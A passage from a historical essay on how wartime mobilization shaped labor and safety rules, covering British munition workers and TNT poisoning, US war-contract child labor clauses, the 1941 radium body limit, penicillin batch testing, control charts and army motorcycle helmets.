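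Comparing hours and output within the same week may miss part of the effect. Pencavel's *Recovery from Work and the Productivity of Working Hours* returns to munition workers to examine whether a long week leaves them too little time to recover before the next. This may be so, since Vernon's fuse turners took weeks to speed up after their hours fell.

### TNT

Shell filling exposed workers, most of them women, to TNT (trinitrotoluene). TNT turned their skin yellow, so people nicknamed them "canaries". In some workers it destroyed the liver, a condition doctors called toxic jaundice. By the summer of 1915 the Home Office's medical inspector had found 46 cases among munition workers, two of them fatal, and the government made doctors report the disease.

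TNT poisoning worsened in late 1916. Hansard (1916), the official record of Parliament, lists 95 cases and 28 deaths from January to September. Hansard (1918) lists 86 cases and 23 deaths for the last three months of the year. The total for 1916 was therefore 181 cases and 51 deaths, nearly half of them in the final quarter. A minister counted 41 deaths in the six months to the end of October, so at least 13 must have occurred in October alone.

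Doctors notified 430 cases of toxic jaundice from all causes, including 111 deaths, between the start of reporting and the end of 1918. Subtracting the 1916 figures leaves at most about 220 cases and 55 deaths for 1917 and 1918 combined.

The Ministry of Munitions relied mainly on rotation to protect workers from TNT poisoning. Except in cases of necessity, its rules limited women to a fortnight at a time on TNT before they moved to safer work. Workers were still dying when the official view of the cause changed. In November 1916, according to Hansard, a Home Office minister said there was now reason to blame absorption through the skin more than fumes, which would make gloves and washing more important than fans. The Medical Research Committee published a report on the causes and prevention of TNT poisoning at the end of 1917, according to The National Archives.

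Reported cases fell by about two-thirds. In 1918 a minister compared the 86 cases and 23 deaths of late 1916 with 29 cases and 4 deaths, apparently for the same quarter of 1917, and credited the preventive measures. He did not say how many people were handling TNT in each period, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules.

The rules did not protect every worker. In October 1916 Hansard recorded the death of a woman whom the government had sent to a factory as an examiner. She was not the firm's employee, and because of a misunderstanding about her position, nobody had applied the usual precautions to her. Another woman developed fatal jaundice after working with TNT for a continuous fortnight at a factory that could not rotate its workers because it was unfinished.

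Blayney cites research by Antonia Ineson and Deborah Thom showing that the Health of Munition Workers Committee was willing to help managers play down the harm from TNT to keep up the supply of shells. Concern for output had made the Committee a strong critic of long hours, but it weakened the Committee's criticism of TNT, because a factory could replace a poisoned shell filler more easily than it could do without the explosive.

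Weaker inspection may have added to the danger. In Hansard's *Cases of Poisoning*, an MP asked the Home Secretary how far relaxed factory inspection explained a rise in industrial disease in the first half of 1916. His figures included anthrax, which had risen from 29 cases to 53 in a year. Workers generally caught anthrax from wool and hides, so heavy army orders for cloth and leather might explain that increase, but TNT could not.

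TNT is also a poor example of war reviving a stalled reform, because few people had filled shells with it before 1914. The war created the mass exposure that the rules then reduced. Aircraft workers also got toxic jaundice, from "dope", a varnish for fabric wings. That problem was simpler to solve, and the cases stopped after manufacturers removed the ingredient responsible.

### Welfare orders

The rules on TNT covered only one substance, but the Police, Factories, etc. (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act of 1916 gave the Home Secretary a much wider power. Where factory conditions called for it, he could issue a welfare order requiring the employer to provide things such as protective clothing, washing facilities, first aid, seats, drinking water and somewhere to eat. Earlier factory law had concentrated on hours, machinery and sanitation, and had left most of these provisions to the employer's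 discretion.

The war gave the government a practical reason to improve factory welfare. *Industrial Welfare and Labour Regulation in Britain* connects its wartime welfare policy to labor shortages and to strikes that threatened the war effort. The Ministry of Munitions set up a welfare department in December 1915 under Seebohm Rowntree, a Quaker manufacturer. Greenwood's figures on women leaving factories suggest why officials cared, and he reported that far fewer left where welfare departments were effective.

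Munition workers were the immediate concern, but the welfare power covered factories in general and came from an ordinary Act of Parliament, so it didn't lapse when the emergency ended. The Home Office was still issuing welfare orders for particular trades in the 1920s. The power was a more durable gain than the limit on hours, although factories had to act only if an order covered their trade.

### What lasted, and what Britain relearned in 1940

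In its final report in April 1918, the Committee said that the hours it had recommended two years earlier were now too long. Most of British industry moved to a 48-hour week soon after the war, through collective agreements between unions and employers rather than a general law. The research gave the unions a good argument and may have made employers less afraid of losing output. It was probably a supporting cause, since labor movements across Europe had been demanding the change for decades. Most western European countries adopted some form of eight-hour law by the autumn of 1919, and few of them can have done so because of Vernon's research on fuse turners.

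In July 1918 the government created the Committee's direct successor, the Industrial Fatigue Research Board, to study hours, fatigue and health in every industry. By 1920 it had 25 investigators, including Vernon. The Board could publish findings but had no power to prevent overwork, and its first annual report said it was "not itself concerned with the alteration of existing conditions". It was also wary of the unions, and refused to support Vernon's research into shipyard workers who deliberately held back output. Yet it had little union representation until 1924, which McIvor thinks may have deepened the labor movement's suspicion of it. The Board continued after the war and became the Industrial Health Research Board in 1928.

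Despite that knowledge, the next government repeated the mistake. After the evacuation from Dunkirk in the early summer of 1940, when invasion seemed close, British arms factories went over to very long hours and seven-day weeks. Output jumped, then sagged as people tired, and within weeks the government was urging factories to bring back the day of rest. A short burst of long hours was easier to defend than it had been in 1914, because officials had good reason to think that the next few weeks might decide the war, but it was a mistake to continue once the gains in output had faded.

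The recovery came faster than in the First World War, when two years had passed between the suspension of limits and the General Order. Ernest Bevin, the trade union leader who became Minister of Labour in May 1940, had sat on the Industrial Health Research Board in the 1930s. He used emergency powers to issue two orders that year. One let factory inspectors require firms doing war work to provide doctors, nurses and welfare supervisors. The other let the ministry require a canteen at any such factory with more than 250 workers. In November 1915, the Health of Munition Workers Committee had urged employers to set up canteens, and two months later it urged them to set up medical and nursing schemes, but employers could decline.

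## What did American war contracts do for labor standards in 1917 to 1919?

In 1917 the American federal government lacked the power Bevin later had in Britain to give orders to private factories, because the states regulated them. Its main influence over manufacturers was as a customer, so a lot depended on what officials wrote into war contracts besides the price, quantity and delivery date.

### Deadlines without safety conditions

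American factories were making explosives for Britain and France long before the United States entered the war in April 1917. *Industrial Poisons Used in the Making of Explosives*, by the physician Alice Hamilton (1917), describes 40 of these plants, which she visited between April and December 1916. They employed about 90,000 people, roughly 30,000 of whom were exposed to poisons in their work.

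Hamilton thought haste was the industry's chief evil. Firms signed contracts with deadlines and began building at once. When labor and machinery arrived late, owners who feared losing the contract started production in unfinished plants. They installed whatever sped up production and put off washrooms and exhaust fans for the fumes. One plant that cost several million dollars ran for 17 months without anywhere for the men to wash. The men ate lunch in the shade of a railway bridge with poisonous dust on their hands.

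Hamilton found 2,504 cases of poisoning and 50 deaths in 28 of the plants over about a year. Nitric acid and the nitrogen oxide fumes it gives off accounted for 1,389 of the cases and 28 of the deaths. A man could breathe the fumes, go home feeling fairly well, and suffocate that night as fluid filled his lungs. TNT caused 701 cases and 12 deaths.

The true totals must have been higher, because Hamilton counted only cases that doctors reported to her from their own knowledge. At one shell-filling factory, the physician gave her his full record of nearly 300 TNT cases and two deaths. At another, the physician told her nothing, but outside doctors reported five deaths. If TNT killed the same proportion of its victims in both factories, the second had about 750 cases, and Hamilton's total includes only five of them. She noted that, oddly, the best-managed factories seemed to have the most illness.

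These contracts penalized firms for late delivery but not for poisoning their workers. Congress passed no law on the hazards Hamilton described. A voluntary code apparently followed, and the firms most likely to adopt it were the careful ones whose doctors had kept records for Hamilton. In *Industrial Poisoning in Making Coal-Tar Dyes and Dye Intermediates* (1921), a later study of an industry that used many of the same chemicals, Hamilton credited better conditions to experience and the closing of small works.

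### General Orders No. 13

The day after the United States declared war, the Council of National Defense, which coordinated mobilization, asked the Labor Department to reprint the British research on munition workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Army's Ordnance Department later set standards for the plants that supplied its weapons and ammunition in *General orders 13* (1917), dated November 15. *How the Government Handled Its Labor Problems During the War* (1919), the Bureau of Industrial Research's handbook on the wartime agencies, quotes the order's argument that most safeguards for labor were "the mechanisms of efficiency".

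Under the order, no adult should have to work more than ten hours a day. Employers should try to limit women to eight hours, even in states that allowed nine or ten, and should keep them off night shifts. Workers should have rest periods, enough time for meals and Saturday afternoons off. The Quartermaster General, who bought the Army's clothing and general supplies, soon adopted the same standards.

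But the Ordnance Department issued the standards as "suggestions" and had no means of enforcing them. According to the handbook, they were not difficult to apply in plants with cost-plus contracts, where the government covered the costs. Elsewhere the department relied on persuasion and publicity. The Council of National Defense's *Transmitting Plans and Material for Exhibits* (1918) urged its state women's committees to display the standards at state and county fairs, with posters and "voiceless speeches".

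Nobody was responsible for checking every plant, so the evidence on compliance comes from individual firms. Women at one packing-box factory with ordnance work had Saturday afternoons off but worked nine and three-quarter hours on the other five days, which met the ten-hour limit but not the eight-hour goal. Another firm asked to keep about 125 women past 10 p.m. assembling launchers for gas bombs. The request suggests that some employers thought they needed permission to depart from the standards and expected to get it.

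Mary Van Kleeck, who ran the Labor Department's new Woman in Industry Service, proposed using permits to control exceptions that let women work at night. Under her plan, which survives with the War Labor Policies Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (1919), the War or Navy Department would decide whether production required night work. Her staff would investigate the plant first and set conditions, such as an eight-hour limit, equal pay and a canteen. She warned that the plan would need more inspectors than she could afford.

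The National War Labor Board worked from the principle that employers should not relax existing health and safety safeguards. But the board settled disputes that were brought to it, so workers who did not complain got little from the principle.

### From Keating-Owen to a contract clause

Child labor is a clearer test of what a contract could do, because within a year the government imposed almost the same standard first by law and then by contract.

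Reformers had sought a national rule on child labor for more than a decade. The 1900 census had found an estimated 1.75 million working children aged 10 to 15, according to the ABA Journal article *June 3, 1918*. Senator Albert Beveridge's 1906 proposal became the basis of the eventual law, the US National Archives reports. From 1908, Lewis Hine photographed children in mills, mines and canneries for the National Child Labor Committee.

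Congress passed the Keating-Owen Act in September 1916, while the country was still at peace. State child labor laws varied widely, and Congress used its power over interstate trade to regulate factories. The act barred a factory from shipping goods across state lines if it employed children under 14. The ban also applied if children aged 14 or 15 worked more than eight hours a day, more than six days a week, or between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m. The minimum age for mines was 16.

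The first federal child labor law was due to take effect on September 1, 1917. That summer its opponents, led by southern textile manufacturers, asked Congress to postpone it until after the war because the draft was making labor scarce. The Children's Bureau's *Administration of the First Federal Child-Labor Law* (1921) says that Congress and the officials running the war refused, citing British and French experience. The bureau, a Labor Department agency that enforced the act, thought violations of state child labor laws had probably fallen during the first winter of the war.

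Southern cotton manufacturers also challenged the act in court. Their committee found a plaintiff, Roland Dagenhart, and paid his legal expenses. Dagenhart worked in a North Carolina mill with his sons Reuben, 14, and John, 12. The act would have shortened Reuben's 60-hour week and ended John's job. On June 3, 1918, the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*. The majority held that Congress could regulate trade between states but that manufacturing was not trade. Reuben, who grew up undersized and poorly educated, later said that keeping the law would have been good for all the children in the state.

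On July 12, less than six weeks after the ruling, the War Labor Policies Board voted unanimously to put the act's limits for factories into all war contracts. The Labor Department had created the board, led by the lawyer Felix Frankfurter, to give the government's purchasing agencies a common labor policy.

The clause also required contractors to obey the laws of the state where they worked. War contracts had sometimes protected firms from state labor laws. Some manufacturers had refused to admit state inspectors, arguing that state law did not cover work for the federal government, and some state courts had declined to punish contractors.

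### Why a buyer could do what Congress could not

The clause was a contract term, not a law, so the Court's ruling did not block it. Keating-Owen had applied to every factory that shipped goods across a state line, but a firm that disliked the clause could turn down the order. Julia Lathrop, chief of the Children's Bureau, wrote in *Children's Bureau and Child Labor* in October 1918 that the government had long attached conditions to its contracts and had become, directly and indirectly, the greatest employer in the world.

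Some employers rejected this distinction. A Connecticut manager told inspectors that lawyers had advised him and other manufacturers to ignore the clause because the Supreme Court had already found the same standards unconstitutional. The American Cotton Manufacturers' Association complained that the clause defied the spirit of the ruling. It also feared that labor would shift between mills with government orders and mills without them.

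Mills could turn down Army contracts, and most southern cotton mills did. The Quartermaster Corps placed very few contracts with them once the clause was in general use, so the clause did little for children in the region that had fought the act hardest.

Canneries escaped for a different reason. The Army and Navy took a large part of the canned food produced in 1918, but the canners did not make it under military contracts. The board's chairman hoped that the Food Administration, which licensed food producers, would write the same terms into its licenses. The Food Administration's heads declined because they doubted that regulating labor was one of their agency's purposes. In Virginia that August, inspectors interviewed 486 children under 16 in canneries, and 130 of them were under 12.

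### What the inspectors found

The board could vote for a clause, but each purchasing agency had to add it to its own contract forms. The Navy was among the slowest to act, even though Franklin Roosevelt, then its Assistant Secretary, was one of its representatives on the board.

| Purchasing agency | What it did with the clause |
|---|---|
| Housing Corporation | Used it in general construction contracts from about August 15, 1918 |
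| War Department | Ordered it on August 30, and had it in practically all new contracts by the Armistice of November 11 |
| Navy Department | Reported an order in October, but had not generally used it by April 1919 |
| Emergency Fleet Corporation, which built merchant ships | Never adopted it |

The War Department bought most of the government's war goods, so its decision mattered most. But it began using the clause generally only about a month before the fighting stopped.

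The Children's Bureau was responsible for inspections, using money the president provided in August. Its staff first had to find out which firms had contracts, because no office in Washington kept a full list and some purchasing bureaus reported a contract only a month or more after work had begun. The inspectors visited 324 plants, not counting shipyards.

The bureau began in Connecticut, where the law let children of 14 and 15 work ten hours a day. Only 18 of the 116 plants it visited were working under the clause at the time. In most plants making government goods, the bureau found the clause "generally unknown or disregarded". Head offices in other cities often kept the contracts and sent the factory only the production specifications. Even some War Department representatives responsible for making sure contractors kept to their terms did not know the clause existed.

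State officials and employers told the inspectors that most Connecticut factories had kept to the eight-hour day for children while Keating-Owen was in force, and that some had dismissed everyone under 16. After the Court's ruling, they went back to the old hours. The inspectors found 2,079 children aged 14 or 15 at work, and more than 1,900 of them worked longer hours than the old federal limit allowed. Most were in plants that the contract clause did not cover, so the figure mainly shows how much protection children lost when the law was struck down. Still, the same employers had obeyed the standard when it was law, and few of those bound to it by contract seem to have been aware of it.

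The comparison is a little unfair to the clause. Employers had a year to prepare for Keating-Owen, which Congress and the newspapers had debated at length, while the clause was only weeks old when inspections started. The bureau said a first inspection was not a fair test, and it had no chance to return to plants where it had reported violations. Many visits also came after the Armistice, when factories had less work. In New Hampshire, only one child on war work worked more than eight hours, and that factory's contract predated the clause.

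Shipyard contracts had no such clause. After receiving complaints, the bureau inspected 110 shipbuilding plants in 23 states and found 1,618 children under 16, including 143 under 14. Of these children, 447 were doing jobs that state rules prohibited as too dangerous. The Emergency Fleet Corporation's contracts gave it the power to issue written instructions on working conditions, but it issued no general instructions on child labor, even to government-owned yards.

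### After the Armistice

On February 11, 1919, Frankfurter told the War Labor Policies Board that he was resigning and that the Secretary of Labor wanted the board to end by May. Members discussed a permanent body to coordinate labor policy, but the board closed without one. Its plan for a central register of contracts, which inspectors had needed all along, was still under negotiation when the war ended.

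The government also let the Working Conditions Service expire. The service was supposed to advise companies and set standards for safety, sanitation and ventilation in war plants, so it could have applied lessons like Hamilton's on washrooms and fans to many industries.

The Woman in Industry Service survived, and in 1920 Congress made it permanent as the Women's Bureau, under Mary Anderson, who had been Van Kleeck's deputy. It had support that the Working Conditions Service probably lacked, since women's unions and consumer groups had campaigned for a women's office and women were about to gain the vote nationwide. The bureau could investigate and publish, but it could not order factories to make changes. It published *Women Workers and Industrial Poisons* (Hamilton, 1926), an address from a conference it had held that January.

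Congress replaced the child labor clause with a tax. From April 25, 1919, a factory that broke nearly the same age and hour limits owed 10 percent of its net profits. The tax covered canneries, shipyards and southern mills as well as government suppliers. The clause had therefore only partly filled a gap of less than eleven months between two federal laws, and the War Department had used it widely for about the last seven months. Mobilization gave children at most this partial protection through war contracts, because Congress had adopted the standard before the country entered the war and restored it through ordinary legislation soon after the fighting ended.

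DocsTeach's *Keating-Owen Child Labor Act* notes that the Supreme Court also struck down the tax, in 1922. Congress proposed a constitutional amendment in 1924, but too few states ratified it. A lasting federal limit came only with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which the Supreme Court upheld, according to DocsTeach.

By then Congress had also gone back to setting labor conditions in contracts. Rice wrote in *The Law of the National War Labor Board* (1942) that the government had abandoned the labor principles of 1918 during the 1920s and revived most of them during the Depression, which he called a "new economic emergency". In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which industries had adopted codes on wages and hours. Congress responded in 1936 with the Walsh-Healey Act, which set labor standards for federal suppliers, and Roosevelt, now president,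 signed it.

The Walsh-Healey Act applied to supply contracts worth more than $10,000. It required minimum wages and overtime pay, set a minimum age of 16 for boys and 18 for girls, and barred working conditions hazardous to health and safety. Because it was a statute, a purchasing department could not leave the terms out, as the Navy had in 1918. When steel companies challenged the wage rules, the Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government, like a private buyer, could set the terms of its purchases.

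The Labor Department could still grant exceptions. In November 1942, as war production rose, the departments in charge of it asked for younger workers, and the Secretary of Labor lowered the minimum age for girls.

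## Which tests and exposure limits came out of the Second World War?

The Walsh-Healey Act banned hazardous conditions but gave no figure for how much of a poison was hazardous. Inspectors can do little with such a rule without a limit or a test. Mobilization for the Second World War produced both, though the war's role varied considerably from case to case. The table gives short answers to the five questions for four cases.

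| Case | Hazard and remedy known before? | Peacetime efforts failed? | Wartime body or power? | Enforced? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium limit (US, 1941) | Hazard yes, but no agreed number | Partly | The Navy asked, a civilian bureau advised | Unclear | Yes |
| Penicillin batch tests (US, 1943) | Similar tests existed, but the drug was new | No | Military purchasing | Yes | Until 1982 |
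| Control charts (US, 1941–45) | Yes | Slow uptake | War Department | Indirectly, by Army inspection | In part |
| Motorcycle helmets (UK, 1941) | Yes, in racing | Hardly tried on the roads | Army order | Yes, for soldiers | Civilians waited until 1973 |

### Radium in the body

The First World War had created the radium paint industry. Particles from the radium made the zinc sulfide in the paint glow, so pilots and sailors could read their instruments in the dark. One company in Orange, New Jersey, employed as many as 250 young women to paint dials. Many shaped their brushes to a point with their lips. Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University professor whom the company hired, estimated that a painter could swallow half a gram of paint a day this way. The body treats radium much like calcium and deposits it in the bones, where it gives off radiation for the rest of the person's life.

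In 1924 a dentist described a strange decay of the jaw in a dial painter. The next year Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, reported that the bodies of living painters gave off gamma rays and that their breath contained radon, the gas that radium turns into. Flinn reported in 1926 that he had found no industrial hazard, and he did not accept that radioactive material was to blame until 1928. In June 1928 the company settled with five women who had sued it, without admitting liability.

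Everyone involved now knew that swallowing radium was dangerous, but nobody had established how much a worker could safely carry. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2022) describes the Public Health Service as reluctant to confront a lucrative industry. The Service held a one-day conference in December 1928, measured hundreds of workers and unexposed people in 1929 and 1930, and published the results in late 1933 with 28 recommendations. The investigators had found as much as 3.5 micrograms of radium in people who started work after 1926, when employers were already discouraging lip-pointing. Their gamma-ray readings had a probable error of 0.3 micrograms and could be as high as 0.8 for people who had never worked with radium, so nobody could have checked a much lower limit with that equipment.

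The government's measurement laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards, also published a handbook for people who handled radium, but its 1938 edition mainly covered radiation from outside the body. It advised workers to keep their distance from the radium and work quickly.

Robley Evans, a young physicist, supplied the missing measurements. Radium in the body keeps producing radon. Some of the gas leaves in the breath, and the rest decays inside the body and gives off gamma rays. Evans measured the two portions separately and added them. To measure the gamma rays, he had the person bend into an arc so that the head, hips and feet were all one meter from a Geiger counter. By 1940 he and his colleagues had dependable measurements for 27 people.

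The Navy needed large numbers of luminous dials, and Captain Charles Stephenson, a Navy doctor, pressed Evans and the Bureau for a safety standard. The Bureau appointed nine men, including Evans, Martland and Flinn, along with representatives of the Navy, the Labor Department and the radium industry. They published their handbook in May 1941, seven months before the United States entered the war.

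Of the 27 people, seven had 0.5 micrograms of radium or less in their bodies and no symptoms. The other 20 had between 1.2 and 23 micrograms, and all were ill. The committee therefore set the limit at 0.1 micrograms, a fifth of the highest amount in anyone without symptoms and a twelfth of the lowest amount in anyone who was ill. In 1927, chemists had found 48.4 micrograms, more than 400 times the limit, in the exhumed body of Amelia Maggia, a painter who died in 1922.

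The data did not single out 0.1, since 0.2 would also have been well below every known injury. *Robley Evans in the Wild West* (Health Physics Society Newsletter, 1996) quotes Evans's account of the choice. He proposed a level at which the members would feel "perfectly comfortable" if their own wives or daughters were the workers, then asked each of the others in turn whether 0.1 would do, and they all agreed. Coursey notes that the committee left this rationale out of the handbook.

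Seven healthy people is a small sample. If the true risk of illness at those levels had been one in three, all seven would still have stayed healthy about 6 percent of the time. The 27 also included only people who had lived long enough for Evans to measure them, and many of the painters had died before anyone measured them.

However, the limit had another margin of safety, which made up for some of this. The people with symptoms had carried radium for 20 years or more, and the body gets rid of most of the radium it takes in. A woman with 1.2 micrograms left in 1940 had probably held far more in the 1920s, when the damage began. The committee based its limit on what remained but applied it as a ceiling that a worker should never exceed. *Radium in Humans*, a review of the American studies, estimates that this made the limit ten to a hundred times safer than it looked.

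It is harder to show that the limit protected anyone. The handbook was only advice, and the committee had no power to close a workshop. According to *Radium in Humans*, workers hired during the war did not take in more radium than those hired before it, and researchers have found no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the trade after 1925. But that cutoff comes 16 years before the handbook, and the end of lip-pointing probably explains most of the improvement. The evidence is also incomplete, because researchers identified 804 people hired between 1940 and 1944 whose radium levels nobody measured.

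The Navy's demand explains why the limit appeared in 1941. But Evans had developed his methods in peacetime, prompted partly by the death in 1932 of a rich industrialist who drank radium water as a tonic. The Bureau had also been revising its radium handbooks every few years. It would probably have published some limit during the 1940s anyway, but the war brought it forward in time for a new group of workers.

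The radium limit mattered most for plutonium, which the committee had not considered. When the Manhattan Project began making plutonium, nobody knew what it did to people. Scientists could compare the effects of plutonium and radium in animals, then scale the human radium limit up or down. They needed the human figure because animal results alone could be misleading. Evans had found that rats needed about 150 times as much radium as people, weight for weight, to develop the same chronic symptoms. In 1953 the National Bureau of Standards published a handbook of such limits, *Maximum Permissible Amounts of Radioisotopes in the Human Body*.

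### A certificate for every batch of penicillin

Drug companies had not pursued Alexander Fleming's 1928 discovery of penicillin, so before the war there was none to test, and no campaign for testing it could have failed. In 1941 the United States did not have enough to treat one patient, according to Henry Welch's *Certification of Antibiotics* (1956). Welch had run the testing program at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since it began.

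Penicillin, which manufacturers extracted from vats of mold broth, was hard to make consistently. Early American batches contained 100 to 200 units of activity per milligram, compared with 1,667 for pure crystals of the sodium salt, so at most about an eighth of the powder was the drug. Some of the impurities could cause fever. A weak batch was just as dangerous, because a soldier with an infected wound might get a full course of injections but too little penicillin.

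The FDA was already testing and certifying batches of coal-tar dyes when Congress extended the requirement to insulin on December 22, 1941. Congress acted because the University of Toronto's insulin patent, which the university had used to police the drug's quality, was about to expire. The law was not a wartime reform, although it passed two weeks after Pearl Harbor.

In September 1943 the armed forces and the War Production Board asked the FDA to test each lot of penicillin. Six technicians with homemade apparatus tested the country's entire output for the armed forces. The military wrote FDA inspection into its purchasing specifications, so companies had to submit samples to sell to their main customer. This contract condition was like the child labor clause of 1918 but much easier to enforce, because the FDA tested the drug in its own laboratory and lots that failed were not shipped.

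Technicians checked each lot of penicillin for strength, sterility, toxicity, fever-causing impurities, acidity and moisture. To measure strength, they spread bacteria over a plate of jelly and placed a little of the sample on it. The penicillin killed the bacteria as it seeped outward, leaving a clear ring that was wider for stronger samples. They compared the ring with those made by known doses to find the number of units. To detect fever-causing impurities, they injected samples into rabbits' ears and took the rabbits' temperatures.

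By June 1945 factories were making enough penicillin for civilians too, and civilian supplies did not depend on military contracts. On July 6, with the war against Japan still going on, the U.S. Congress amended the drug law so that nobody could legally sell penicillin unless it came from a certified or officially released batch. The FDA's parent agency was to set the standards of strength, quality and purity needed to ensure "safety and efficacy of use". This went further than the ordinary rules for new drugs, which then required evidence of safety but not proof that a drug worked.

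The drug companies supported the bill, which passed both houses on a voice vote. In return they wanted fast testing and assurances that certification would be temporary and that the government would not extend it to drugs in general. The law let officials exempt a drug once testing was no longer necessary. Established companies may also have noticed that tests and fees would be a greater burden for small newcomers.

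Over about ten years the FDA examined 150,000 batches of penicillin and the other antibiotics that Congress had added to the program. The agency rejected, or the makers withdrew, more than 1,000 batches, about 0.7 percent. Welch put the substandard batches at more than 70 million daily doses and the cost of testing at seven hundredths of a cent per dose. He had an interest in presenting the program well. In 1959 a magazine revealed that he had paid posts at two antibiotics journals in which drug companies bought advertising and reprints. The posts had earned him about $250,000 over several years. A National Academy of Sciences committee nonetheless found no favoritism in his division's decisions.

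Better evidence that the tests were useful comes from products the FDA exempted from them. It exempted some forms of crystalline penicillin, and an ointment containing another antibiotic, after deciding that manufacturers had mastered making them. It ended these exemptions in 1972 because it had found unsterile penicillin and many weak batches of the ointment. In 1971, a quarter of a century after the law, 0.75 percent of the antibiotic batches it tested still failed.

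The "temporary" program lasted until 1982, when the FDA exempted the remaining antibiotics, and Congress repealed the law in 1997. One reason it lasted so long is that an ordinary statute authorized it and fees funded it, so it kept its authority and budget after the war ended. The program gave the FDA about 15 years of experience in judging whether drugs worked before Congress required proof of effectiveness for all new drugs in 1962.

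The war created the demand for these tests by turning penicillin from a laboratory curiosity into a mass-produced drug within about two years. Penicillin is therefore a weaker example of a stalled reform, under the first of the five questions, than the radium limit. It is a better example of what a buyer can do by insisting on a test before delivery.

### Control charts

The penicillin testers could spare a little of each lot. Many munitions are harder to check because testing destroys them. The only sure way to find out how long a grenade fuse burns is to burn it, so a factory can test a few fuses out of thousands and has to judge the rest from those.

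Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, devised the control chart in 1924. Products from any process vary a little by chance. The chart shows how much variation to expect from chance alone, so a sample outside those limits probably has another cause, such as a worn tool or a bad delivery of powder. Shewhart published a full account in 1931, but few companies outside the Bell system adopted the method. Factories were used to sorting good products from bad at the end of the line, few engineers had learned any statistics, and the Depression gave managers little reason to reorganize production.

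The calculation is simple enough for a foreman. Suppose a factory makes grenade fuses that should burn for between 4 and 5 seconds. Every hour an inspector burns five of them and records two numbers, the average time and the range, which is the longest time minus the shortest. After 25 hours of steady production, the hourly averages themselves average 4.50 seconds, and the ranges average 0.40 seconds. For samples of five, a standard table gives a multiplier of 0.577, so the limits are:

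4.50 ± (0.577 × 0.40) = 4.50 ± 0.23

An hourly average between 4.27 and 4.73 seconds is nothing to worry about. The multiplier places the limits three standard errors from the center, so chance would cause a false alarm only about once in 370 samples.

Suppose the five fuses tested in one hour burn for 4.05, 4.10, 4.20, 4.25 and 4.40 seconds. All five meet the specification, so an inspector who only passed or failed each fuse would see no problem. But their average is 4.20 seconds, which is below the lower limit for the average, so the foreman should stop and look for the cause. If the process has shifted to an average of 4.20 seconds, about one fuse in eight, up from about one in 550, will burn for less than 4 seconds, which is short enough to kill the soldier throwing the grenade.

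A control chart is a safety practice only when the defect it catches could hurt someone. The same chart could track the thickness of a mess tin, and the War Department wanted the method for both uses because it saved materials and time and required fewer inspectors. At the department's request, the American Standards Association, a private body that coordinated industrial standards, formed a committee led by Shewhart's colleague Harold Dodge. The association published two guides in 1941 and a third, on controlling quality during production, in 1942. These American War Standards gave instructions that no law required companies to follow.

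From 1942 inspectors from the Army's Ordnance Department put pressure on suppliers by increasingly accepting or rejecting whole shipments based on random samples, so a supplier whose process had drifted could get an entire lot back. The government also paid for training. In July 1942 Stanford University held a course for engineers and inspectors from war industries, taught in part by W. Edwards Deming, a government statistician who had worked with Shewhart. The War Production Board then sponsored short, intensive courses around the country until 1945, and several hundred organizations sent staff.

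Here the war clearly sped up the use of an existing method. The method was 17 years old when the first guides came out, and they used Shewhart's mathematics. Mobilization added a customer who sent back bad lots and a free course on how to avoid making them. It is impossible to say how many accidents the charts prevented, because fuse designs and workers' experience also changed during those years.

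People from the wartime courses helped found the American Society for Quality Control in 1946. But many American firms stopped keeping their charts once the Army's inspectors had gone and civilian customers would buy almost anything the firms could make. Deming lectured on the method in Japan in 1950, and manufacturers there took it up more eagerly than American manufacturers had.

### Helmets for army riders

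Crash helmets also predated the Second World War. Eric Gardner, a doctor at the Brooklands racetrack in England, had one made from canvas and shellac, and the organizers of the Isle of Man motorcycle races required helmets in 1914. Ordinary riders went without them, and no one made much effort to change that.

Hugh Cairns, an Australian-born brain surgeon, was one of the doctors who treated T. E. Lawrence ("Lawrence of Arabia"), who died of head injuries after a motorcycle crash in 1935. When the Second World War began, the Army put thousands of young men on motorcycles to carry messages, often on blacked-out roads. In October 1941 Cairns reported in the *British Medical Journal* that 2,279 motorcyclists and passengers had died on British roads in the first 21 months of the war, most often from head injuries. He had seen only seven injured riders who wore helmets, and all seven survived.

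Seven cases could not prove much, and because Cairns saw only people who reached a hospital, he would have missed any helmeted rider who died at the roadside. But physics supports his view that helmets protect the head. A head falling from about 1.8 meters hits the ground at about 6 meters per second. If it stops within half a centimeter, its average deceleration is more than 360 times gravity. If a shell and lining let it stop over two and a half centimeters, the average falls to about 73 times gravity. The shell also spreads the force over more of the skull.

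In November 1941 the Army made helmets compulsory for its motorcyclists on duty. It did not need a new law to do this, and it had a motive that a civilian ministry lacked, because it paid to train each rider and lost his services when he was hurt.

In 1946 Cairns published monthly figures showing that motorcyclists' deaths had fallen after the order. Some of that decline must have had other causes. The government ended the basic petrol ration for private motorists in 1942, which took many civilian riders off the road, and people had learned to cope with the blackout. His direct comparisons of injuries among army riders, made with the physicist A. H. S. Holbourn, are better evidence of the helmet's effect.

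Motorcycle helmets and the danger to riders both predated the war, but during it the Army was willing to make thousands of riders wear helmets, and the surgeon Cairns was in a position to study the results. This achieved very little for civilians. A rule covering all riders on British roads took effect only in June 1973, almost 32 years after Cairns's first article, although the evidence had been available for most of that time. The government held back partly because of the argument that adults should be free to risk their own heads, which opponents were still making in Parliament in 1973 and which the Army had never had to answer.

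## Did government seizure make American coal mines safer?

The British Army could order its riders to wear helmets because it employed them. The American government put itself in a similar position with coal miners in May 1946, when it seized soft-coal mines across the country to end a strike. The Supreme Court later held that the seizure had made the miners federal employees. Within ten weeks of the seizure, they had a national safety code of a kind Congress had never passed. Mine disasters were also pushing Congress toward federal regulation in the same years, so the case allows a comparison between emergency power and disaster as causes of reform.

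### Inspectors without orders to give

When Congress created the Bureau of Mines after Monongah, it limited the agency to research and left regulation of mines to the states. Congress seemed to have little choice under the Constitution. As late as 1936, the Supreme Court held that coal mining was a local activity that Congress could not regulate through its power over interstate commerce. Federal engineers therefore needed the owner's consent to enter a mine. John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, campaigned from the 1930s to make mine safety a federal concern, according to the encyclopedia entry *Centralia Mine Disaster*.

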